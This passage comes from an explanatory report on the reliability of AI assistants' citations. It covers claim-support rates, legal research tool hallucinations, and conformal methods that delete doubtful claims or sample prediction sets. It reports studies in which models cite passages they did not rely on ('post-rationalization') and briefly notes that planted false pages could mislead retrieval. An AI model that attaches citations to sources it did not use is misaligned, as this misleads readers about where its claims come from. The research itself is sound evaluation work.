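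Support was a bigger problem. A language model split the answers into claims that could each be judged true or false on their own, then judged whether the text of the retrieved pages supported them. Depending on the platform and setting, 30–46% of claims had support in the citation next to them. Others had support in a citation elsewhere in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in a page the assistant retrieved but never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page.

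An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training. A claim that rests on an uncited page may also be accurate, but the reader can't find the page.

These percentages are approximate. Amani and colleagues tested the judge on only 30 examples, where it matched the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of pairwise comparisons, only slightly more than expected by chance given how often they used each label. Some pages may also have changed between the conversation and the check, which would make a supported claim look unsupported.

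### Support in long research reports

An assistant writing a long report may draw on dozens of pages, which gives it more chances to cite the wrong page for a fact. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and downloaded the cited page. A model judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the eleven frontier models.

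| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All eleven scored between 39% and 77% on support, although their links nearly always worked. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages could easily trust the report too much. Newer models have replaced most of these and may have different rates.

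More searching made the sources less likely to support the answers. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool uses per question. For GPT-5.4, support fell from 79% at a limit of 2 to 46% at 10 and 17% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic.

Several features of the test could have lowered the support scores:

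- The judge of topic saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the judge of support had the same limit. If it did, any evidence further down a long page counted as missing.
- When the judge was uncertain, the claim counted as unsupported.
- The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which could include the model's own comments.
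- The judge compared each sentence with one source at a time. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages could fail with both.

The judge is also hard to assess. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50–100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't name the model or report how often they agreed with it. Some scores could be too high if the judge was lenient, but the scoring rules were mostly strict, so a patient reader would probably find support somewhat more often than the table shows.

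The same rules may have exaggerated the effect of searching, because a report based on more pages probably has more sentences that combine them. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 79% to 17%. But the experiment covered only two models, and the paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage.

Hirsch and colleagues found a likely reason for the decline when they traced errors through three open-source research systems. In these systems, separate copies of a model search, take notes and write the report. Components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sampled sentences, compared with 62% for a component that summarized all the documents found for a query. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 85% of the errors in the final report arose when the last component assembled it. About 31% of that component's errors were unsupported statements,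 and the rest were citation faults, such as a missing link to a page that contained the fact. Hirsch and colleagues raised the share of supported claims by about 5 points by telling this component to avoid uncited information and giving it excerpts from the pages instead of notes.

Support also depends on how much of each source the model can read. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a model with 4 billion parameters write short reports on the questions behind 63 research papers. Showing it 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. The share was also 58% when Chaganti gave the model the papers' own references. But when the model searched for sources itself, it cited only about 40% of those references. A high support rate therefore doesn't show that an assistant found the most important evidence.

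### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. They reasoned that if the citation moved to the altered passage, the model was probably choosing citations by matching words rather than by where its information came from. They call this post-rationalization.

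The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on four sets of questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model.

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
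2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite.
3. They run the model again and check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

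The citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions and 14.8% on HAGRID. It moved in 9.1% of cases on QAMPARI, which is also based on Wikipedia, and in only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. A rate measured on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of a model's rate in general.

Training models to answer correctly didn't clearly improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so slightly more often, and its rate on RAGTruth rose from 2.9% to 5.9%. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although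 they had been trained to search for their own. Still, the result makes sense because the agents lost no reward for citing the wrong passage.

### What the new control corrects

The earlier experiment counted how often the model cited the altered passage, but not how often it would have cited that passage without the alteration. Khan and Bhuyan measured both and took the difference. The effect of this control depended on where they planted the words.

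Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always picked its most probable token, it would then write the original answer again. If that answer didn't cite the passage for that sentence, the repeated answer wouldn't either, so the control rate is zero by design and the 14% needs no correction.

If the answer had already cited the passage for another sentence, a high citation rate after the passage was altered is not by itself evidence of post-rationalization. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time. In the control, without the planted words, it cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. Counting only the citation attached to the sentence in question gave a rate of 11–20%. The 55% in the earlier study comes from passages of this type, so that is the figure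 the control calls into question.

The control therefore doesn't explain why the rate for uncited passages fell from 57% to 14%. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original phrase, which made up 63–70% of the total. If the model never cited the altered passage in the other answers, their 57% would be roughly 36–40% of all answers, the measure used in the newer study. The remaining gap could come from the model, the choice of phrase, or Command R+'s process of first writing an answer without citations and then a version with them. Nobody has yet run the two models under identical conditions.

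The 57% and 14% figures measure how easily a few planted words can attract a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered one, since it does contain some of the claim's words. Even when a citation stays where it was, the model may have written the sentence from memory.

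Removing a source is a more direct test. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) took news articles away one at a time from a model that forecasts events. Over 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the change in the model's written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. The reasoning was a poor guide to which articles had mattered. As with deleting training documents, though, removing one of two articles that report the same fact may change nothing.

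An outsider can run such tests on any model that accepts documents as input. With an assistant's built-in search, the company's software chooses the documents, and outsiders usually can't remove one and try again.

### Which sites the search engines favor

An answer can be well supported by its sources and still be one-sided if the search engine keeps returning the same kinds of pages. In the donated conversations, ten domains supplied 21% of search results on ChatGPT and 32% on Grok. Reddit and YouTube led on both platforms and ranked high on DeepSeek, but neither was in Claude's top ten. Programming sites such as GitHub were prominent there instead. DeepSeek's results often came from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform.

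Some of the differences between platforms reflect their users, since people who choose Claude may ask more programming questions. But the platforms also differed when Amani and colleagues sent them all the same requests. In that test, ten domains supplied 48% of the results for GPT-5.3-chat and 29% for Grok-4.3.

The assistants narrowed the selection further. ChatGPT cited about 13% of the addresses it retrieved, and the cited pages tended to come from more popular sites than the search results overall. Amani and colleagues treat a site's popularity as a sign of authority, but a popular site can be wrong, and it may contain little about people who seldom write for it. They didn't measure whether these selections made answers less accurate or less fair to any group. An auditor who checked only whether each citation supports its claim would miss the problem, because the answer doesn't show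 the pages that the search engine left out.

### Legal research tools

Law was an early test of commercial claims about retrieval grounding. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the companies' tools on just over 200 legal questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't pick questions to suit a result. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

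By this definition, the three tools hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions. They hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, but far more often than their advertising implied. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them.

LexisNexis's promise was true in a narrow sense, because its links led to real documents. But one answer was wrong even though it linked to a real, relevant case that did describe the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, because the Supreme Court had since overruled that standard. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the source to notice them.

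The study tested products from 2024, so its error rates are out of date. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI collected answers to 200 legal research questions from ChatGPT, three specialized tools and a group of lawyers who weren't allowed to use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the specialized tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialized tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT did better on questions that required the latest information, because it could search the open web. The lawyers had the lowest overall score, 69%, compared with 74–78% for the AI products.

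This doesn't show that Westlaw and Lexis have fixed their problems, since neither took part. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have made the results look better. In April 2026, a US court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). The tool had apparently been in use after August 2025. One case can't establish an error rate, but it means "hallucination-free" can't be literally true.

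### What a citation certifies

The best argument for citations is that they let readers catch errors they would otherwise miss. There is also some evidence that supported claims are more often true. Amani and colleagues had a model with web search rate the factual accuracy of claims from 1 to 5. On ChatGPT, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, and claims without any support averaged 2.84. On Grok, the averages were 4.40 and 3.40. The difference on Claude was too uncertain to interpret. These ratings probably favor supported claims somewhat, because a rater that searches the web can more easily confirm a statement that already appears there.

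Searching doesn't reliably make the whole answer more accurate, though. For requests where the models chose to search, searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's average accuracy rating from 2.81 with search turned off to 3.50, but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's, from 3.41 to 3.29.

Checking a citation's link and quotation confirms that the page exists and contains the quoted words. A careful reader can also confirm that the page supports the claim, but the source may still be wrong, and the model may not have used it. A pharmacist who only wants to know if two drugs are safe together may not care where the model got its answer, provided the cited trial is sound. Someone investigating why an assistant keeps giving wrong doses would care, because correcting a page that the model never used won't change its answers.

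Citations are unusually easy to audit. Without the company's help, an outsider can send an assistant realistic requests, save the cited pages before they change, and have people judge whether those pages support a random sample of the claims. If the judges found support for 77% of 1,000 claims drawn from separate answers, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to those requests on those dates, and the rate could be much lower for some topics or groups of users. The estimate also wouldn't bound the errors in future answers. To get such a bound, a developer can use past labeled answers to decide which doubtful claims to remove.

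## Removing doubtful claims to meet a stated error rate

Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims from an assistant's answer before the user sees it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method, which extends the guarantee of split conformal prediction to free text.

Mohri and Hashimoto handled the lack of a fixed list of options by treating a vague statement as the set of all the more specific statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct because the full answer, that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, implies it. Making an answer vaguer therefore works like adding options to a prediction set, without anyone having to list them. The simplest way to make an answer vaguer is to delete some of its claims.

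### Setting the threshold

The developer needs a calibration set of questions like the ones users will ask. The procedure has six steps.

1. The assistant answers each calibration question, and a language model splits every answer into claims.
2. A scoring rule gives each claim a confidence score. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's rules has the assistant write five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them support the claim.
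3. People compare each claim with a reference, such as Wikipedia, and label it as supported or unsupported.
4. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is supported. This is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim, or zero if the answer has none.
5. The developer sorts these n thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, as in the multiple-choice procedure.
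6. For a new answer, the system splits and scores the claims in the same way and deletes those at or below the threshold. A language model then joins the remaining claims into prose.

Suppose one calibration answer is a short biography of Marie Curie, with these invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.97 | Yes |
| Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences | 0.94 | Yes |
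| Curie studied in Paris | 0.81 | Yes |
| Curie died in 1935 | 0.60 | No (1934) |
| Curie's first daughter was born in 1897 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Curie had three daughters | 0.25 | No (two) |

The threshold for this answer is 0.60. It removes both false claims, along with the true one about the first daughter's birth.

Suppose a calibration set has only nine answers, with thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.88. With α = 0.2, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the common threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.71. A user then asks about Alan Turing.

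| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing was a British mathematician | 0.98 | Kept |
| Turing worked at Bletchley Park during the war | 0.93 | Kept |
| Turing was born in London in 1912 | 0.78 | Kept |
| Turing earned a doctorate at Princeton | 0.66 | Deleted, though true |
| Turing received a knighthood in 1946 | 0.41 | Deleted, and false |

The user reads that Turing was a British mathematician, born in London in 1912, who worked at Bletchley Park during the war.

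The proof applies the ranking argument from the multiple-choice case to the answers' thresholds. With probability 8/10, the new answer's own threshold is no higher than 0.71, in which case the filter removes every false claim. The calibration answer with a threshold of 0.88 is an example of the other 20%. The filter would have kept a false claim in it that scored 0.88.

### What the guarantee covers

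The guarantee is that, for a new question exchangeable with the calibration questions,

P(the reference supports every surviving claim) ≥ 1 − α.

The method bounds the probability that an answer contains at least one unsupported claim, so an answer with one wrong date counts the same as an answer with ten invented facts. As with other conformal guarantees, this probability is an average, and the error rate can differ between topics. Some newer methods adapt the threshold to the prompt to even out these differences. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method.

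This standard is very hard to meet for long answers. If an answer contains 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, each claim would have to be about 99.9% likely to be true. Errors tend to cluster, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name, so more answers are free of errors than if errors were independent. Even so, only about 25–30% of the GPT-4 biographies that Mohri and Hashimoto checked had no false claims.

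An empty answer meets the standard because it contains no claims that could be false. A developer could therefore meet a 90% guarantee by returning nothing for a randomly chosen 90% of requests and leaving the other answers unfiltered.

Some weaker guarantees allow errors. Mohri and Hashimoto also considered requiring only a fraction of the surviving claims, such as 70%, to be true, but found that this saved few additional claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, bounds the expected share of false claims among the remaining ones. A 5% limit would let answers of 100 claims contain an average of five false ones. That is easier to achieve, but a pharmacist reading about a drug interaction can't tell which claims are false.

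### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 inputs from each of three collections: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and MATH (mathematics problems). They labeled GPT-4's claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. They then split each collection in half at random 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other.

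On average, the share of answers without unsupported claims closely matched the target. But with only 25 calibration answers, the measured share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

The share of claims deleted depended on the task. Raising the share of error-free biographies from about 25% to 80% meant deleting around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a gain of about 15 points required deleting a quarter of the claims, and on mathematics a similar gain required deleting only a tenth.

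Some filtered answers were still informative. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost its birth date and a claim about award nominations but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. But an answer about the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera lost everything, and the user got only a suggestion to try a search engine. GPT-4's original answer about John Estes listed four people with that name. The filtered version described only Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist, so the reader would no longer learn that other people shared the name.

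### The splitter, the judge and the reference

The theorem assumes that someone can split an answer into claims and judge each one against a reference that establishes whether it is correct. In practice, language models do much of this work and sometimes make mistakes.

Splitting an answer into claims seems to be the most reliable step. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims, of which only one misstated the original answer and 13 made no sense without context. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 segments from veterinary answers, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly, but no invented or missing claims.

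Some sentences are hard to turn into checkable claims. *MedScore* (2025) gives the example "Take ibuprofen for your pain", which is difficult to verify because medical references don't phrase their contents as instructions. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that splitting text into smaller claims changes the verification results, and that the effect differs between verifiers. A developer who changes the splitter therefore has to calibrate again.

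Judging claims separately also misses the effect of removing one. Suppose an answer says that ibuprofen relieves pain and that people taking warfarin, a blood thinner, should avoid it. If the warning gets a low score, the filter deletes it. The answer still counts as a success because the remaining claim is true, but it is more dangerous without the warning.

Joining the surviving claims into prose can introduce new ones. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this step neither adds nor removes claims, but one of their examples seems to violate the assumption. In it, GPT-4 got the middle term wrong when calculating i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. The filter removed the faulty step and the wrong total, but the rewritten answer included a new equation, i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ = i + i⁻²⁵ + i. This equation is correct, but the filter had never scored it. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the surviving claims next to the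 prose so that users can check the rewriting.

The labeling of claims as true or false is a bigger weakness. Labeling by hand is slow, so later studies often use a language model as the judge. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, on 200 claims from biographies. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, is another name for retrieval grounding.) The judge agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% of the claims and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model labels claims about as well as a person does. But the theorem assumes that every label is correct, and the two students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims.

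If a judge accepts false claims during calibration, the threshold can be too low. The true error rate can then exceed α even when the measured rate does not, because the same judge usually labels the test answers too. A judge that rejects true claims makes the filter delete more claims than it needs to.

The risk is greatest when a model judges its own work. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), one model wrote the search queries and the answers, split the answers into claims and decided which claims were supported. It saw the retrieved documents and a reference answer when judging, but a model that misreads a document while writing may misread it again while judging.

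The choice of reference determines what "supported" means. Mohri and Hashimoto allow the reference to be anything from a few Wikipedia pages to all the facts Google can find. If a biography correctly mentions a book that is missing from the author's Wikipedia page, a judge using only that page will label the claim unsupported. An outdated reference can support a claim that is no longer true, such as the overruled abortion standard in the test of legal research tools.

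Mohri and Hashimoto also counted subjective statements as acceptable. Under that rule, a demeaning generalization about a group wouldn't count as an error if the labeler considered it an opinion. An auditor looking for bias would need separate labels for such statements.

### Reasoning, where claims need their premises

Deleting claims one at a time works poorly for a mathematical argument, because each step may depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a straight line through the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q). The model calculated the slope in two ways, as −3/2 and as −9/(p − 2), set the two equal and correctly found that p = 8. It then miscalculated q. The ordinary filter removed this mistake, but also the step that introduced −9/(p − 2). The next step still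 contained the words "setting these equal", although only one of the two expressions was left.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore defined a stricter standard, coherent factuality. An answer meets this standard if a reader can deduce each claim from the question, earlier claims and accepted background knowledge. They changed the filter to apply this standard.

1. GPT-4o draws a graph of the answer, with an arrow from each claim to the later claims that depend on it.
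2. Each claim gets a risk score, based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers. In the version that worked best at strict targets, half of the score comes from the claims that depend on it.
3. For each possible risk limit, the program keeps the claims below the limit and then removes any claim whose premises are missing.
4. People check whether the resulting partial answers are coherent and correct, and the conformal procedure sets the risk limit from their labels.

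The minimum guarantee holds even if the graph is inaccurate, provided that people judge the partial answers directly. If they save effort by labeling only individual claims and relying on the graph for the rest, an inaccurate graph can make the labels wrong.

On MATH problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The filtered answers also reduced GPT's errors when it used them as a starting point. GPT got 28% of the questions wrong when answering from scratch. When completing an answer filtered at α = 0.1, it got 10.9% wrong with the coherent filter and 16.6% with the ordinary one.

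An argument can be coherent and still not reach a conclusion. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs of long arguments. For biographies, the graphs made no sense, because most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another. A general-purpose assistant would need a way to decide which standard suits each answer.

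In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (July 2026), Mo, Tan and Zhang extended the idea to answers that are still being written. Their system checks each step as the model produces it. If a step seems to break a physical law or doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the model returns to the verified steps and tries another continuation. This addresses a basic limitation of filtering, which can delete a wrong step but can't supply the right one.

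The results are mixed. On a set of physics problems, the checks raised accuracy from 45.8% to 50.1%, about level with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 49.8%. A version without the dependency graph did better than the full system on these problems, at 53.1%, and its reasoning was valid slightly more often. On MATH, the full system got either 48.9% or 47.9% right (the paper's tables give both figures), compared with 71.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

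Repairing answers makes the guarantee harder to establish. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, point out that a repair can introduce claims that weren't in the original answer, so the developer has to calibrate the whole procedure, including repairs. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) takes a related approach, steering the model toward claims with high confidence scores while it writes. The resulting text was more useful than text filtered afterward, especially when claims depended strongly on one another.

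### How much of the answer survives

Chen and colleagues studied whether filtered answers are still useful. They used biographies from FActScore, which covers 601 people, and about 1,000 questions each from MATH and Natural Questions. The model always received a reference text that contained the answer or enough information to work it out. The experiments therefore assume a perfect search, so an empty answer means the system failed to use information it had.

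The usual measure, the share of answers with no false claims, counts empty answers as successes. Chen and colleagues added several others:

- Power is the share of true claims that survive the filter.
- The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty answers whose surviving claims are all true.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of filtered answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.
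- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among questions where the unfiltered answer was sufficient, which separates the filter's damage from the model's own failures.

At strict targets, power was low with every scoring rule tested. The filter met its target largely by removing claims, which left many answers with little or no content.

Rehman and Yeh tested two models on three sets of 60 questions. Their systems searched up to three times per question, basing each new query on the earlier results. Across the six combinations of model and question set, 56–76% of the answers contained only supported claims before filtering. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 95.8–97.2%, but only 4–31% of the claims remained and only 10–51% of the answers had any content left.

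The results look worse if we leave out the empty answers. An empty answer can't contain an error, so all the failures are among the others. In the combination with the fewest non-empty answers, 9.7% of all answers had content and at least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim, so at least 29% of the non-empty answers were faulty. Before filtering, 24–44% of answers were faulty, depending on the combination. The system met its 95% target, but a user who received a non-empty answer may have had little more reason to trust it than an unfiltered one.

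The small calibration sets made the filtering more severe. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, so the rank for a 95% target was 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30. The highest of the 30 thresholds therefore became the threshold for every answer. A single calibration answer with a high-scoring false claim could cause every claim to be removed from most of the other answers.

Poor scores can be just as damaging. Rahali and colleagues had several models answer the same request and another model combine their answers. They scored each claim by how strongly the individual answers supported it. On biographies, filtering kept only 1.7–9.8% of the supported claims, depending on the target, and left 30–75% of the answers empty.

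Agreement between models can be an unreliable sign of truth. Several models may repeat the same misconception, which gives a false claim a high score, while a correct detail that only one model mentions gets a low score. Calibration sets a cutoff in this ranking but can't change the order. Rahali and colleagues tried to improve the order by asking a model to compare each claim with plausible false alternatives. Without documents to consult, the model scored a true claim above a false one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding this test to the agreement score made the ranking worse.

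The table shows how widely the costs vary.

| Study | Material | Target | Share of claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Biographies | 80% | About half |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Mathematics, coherent standard | 90% | Close to 80% |
| Rahali and colleagues | Medical questions | 90% | 37.3% of supported claims |
| Rahali and colleagues | Biographies | 90% | 3.1% of supported claims |
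| Rehman and Yeh | Questions requiring several searches | 95% | 4.4–31.1% |

The studies used different models, judges and scoring rules, so the table can't show which method is best. It does show that knowing the stated factuality level helps very little in predicting how much of an answer the user will get.

### Small models as scorers

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of scoring claims. One was to ask a language model how confident it was that the reference supported the claim. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no answers, and averaging several ratings helped, but asking the model to reason first brought no consistent benefit. Larger models weren't reliably better at scoring. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6-billion-parameter model sometimes beat much larger ones.

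The alternative was an entailment model, a small network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. An entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models on biographies, but the language models kept more of the true claims on mathematics.

Chen and colleagues say that the entailment model needs less than a hundredth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Their estimates imply a smaller gap, with gpt-oss-20b needing about 29 times as much computation as the entailment model and Qwen3-8B about 67 times as much. Averaging five ratings from gpt-oss-20b would widen the gap. In either case, the entailment model needs little enough computation for an outside auditor to run it on many thousands of claims. If its weights are public, the auditor can also confirm that the scoring rule hasn't changed since calibration.

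### When the new answers differ from the calibration answers

Collecting labeled answers is expensive, so a developer might want to reuse old ones after updating the assistant. Chen and colleagues tested this with small open models. They set each model's thresholds once using the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled by hand, and once using that model's own answers to 50 questions.

With the GPT-4 answers, factuality often fell below the target, especially at strict levels, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some entailment models seemed to maintain factuality when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they did so by deleting many more true claims. They were less successful when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the calibration answers must come from the model and scorer that the developer will deploy.

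The two calibration sets were also labeled differently. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims using Google, while Chen and colleagues generally used gpt-5-nano and a fixed reference text. Some of the drop may come from this change in labeling method. Either way, a developer who reuses old labels can't assume the old guarantee still applies. An assistant that gets a new model every few months would need fresh labeled answers each time.

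In another test, Chen and colleagues left the calibration answers unchanged but replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. They had gpt-5-nano write the replacements and kept only those that the model rated as something it could have produced itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. On mathematics, it dropped sharply even at 10%, probably because a small change to a number is hard to detect.

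This is a harsh test. If an answer has 20 true claims, replacing 10% of them adds two convincing errors, and the filter has to catch both. Ordinary use may not produce errors at that rate, but someone might cause them by planting false information in the pages an assistant retrieves.

Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration answers too, while keeping the share in the test answers at 25%. Factuality was still far below the target with only 10% in the calibration set, but it returned to the target when the shares matched, as the theorem predicts for exchangeable cases. To match the shares in practice, a developer would have to know in advance how common such errors would be. General corrections for distribution shift also need some information about how the new cases differ.

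Even when both sets contained the same share of planted false claims, the filter left far more answers empty than when neither set contained any. These convincing false claims scored about the same as true ones, so the filter could remove them only by raising the threshold, which deleted true claims too.

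## Sampling several answers: prediction sets, abstention and the missing right answer

If an assistant gives the wrong year for Marie Curie's death, a filter can only remove it. Asking again may produce the right year, because language models generate text partly at random. Several methods therefore sample many answers to the same question and build a prediction set from them, since free text has no fixed list of options.

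### From samples to a prediction set

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) describes a typical procedure. In its simplest form, it has four steps.

1. The system samples many answers to the question.
2. It groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count together. Azizi compares embeddings to decide which answers belong together.
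3. It ranks the groups from largest to smallest.
4. It keeps a group if the groups ranked above it hold at most a share q of the answers.

To set q, the developer runs the first three steps on calibration questions. Each question's score is the share of answers in groups ranked above the group that matches the known right answer. The developer then picks q from these scores as in the multiple-choice procedure.

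Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra five times, Sydney four times and Melbourne once. The share of samples that gave a more common answer is 0 for Canberra, 0.5 for Sydney and 0.9 for Melbourne. If q is 0.6, the prediction set is {Canberra, Sydney}, because Melbourne's 0.9 exceeds q.

A prediction set doesn't show which of its answers is right. If a pharmacist asks whether a patient can take two drugs together, a set containing both "yes" and "no" is certain to include the right answer but doesn't help the pharmacist decide.

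### Conformal language modeling

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of calibrating the sampling itself. Their system builds the prediction set one answer at a time, using three thresholds.

1. It samples an answer.
2. It rejects the answer if the model gave it too low a probability, adjusted for length, or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise, the answer joins the set.
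3. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. One such score is the quality of the best answer so far.

The developer tries many combinations of the three thresholds on the calibration questions and counts how often each combination produces a set with no acceptable answer. A statistical test then calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were at the tolerated limit. With 100 calibration questions, a 10% limit and a single combination, at most four failures are allowed at the 5% level, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce five or fewer about 5.8% of the time. Testing many combinations requires a stricter standard for each. Among those that pass, the developer picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none passes, the method returns no thresholds.

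The method guarantees, with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration questions, that a new question's set will contain an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time. Quach and colleagues tested it on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping based on the model's own probabilities gave sets less than half as large as stopping after a fixed number of samples.

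These results cover only the targets that the method could reach within 20 samples. Quach and colleagues note that allowing fewer samples narrows the range of targets the method can reach.

### The ceiling set by the samples

A prediction set can contain only answers sampled from the model, so no threshold can raise coverage above the share of questions with a right answer among the samples.

If each of ten samples independently has a 10% chance of being right, all ten are wrong with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The set of ten therefore contains a right answer only about 65% of the time, so the system can't meet a 90% target even if it returns all of them. Meeting that target would take 22 samples.

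High coverage is harder to reach on real questions, because the chance of a right answer varies from question to question. If the model has no chance of giving a right answer to 20% of the questions, coverage can't exceed 80%, however many samples it draws.

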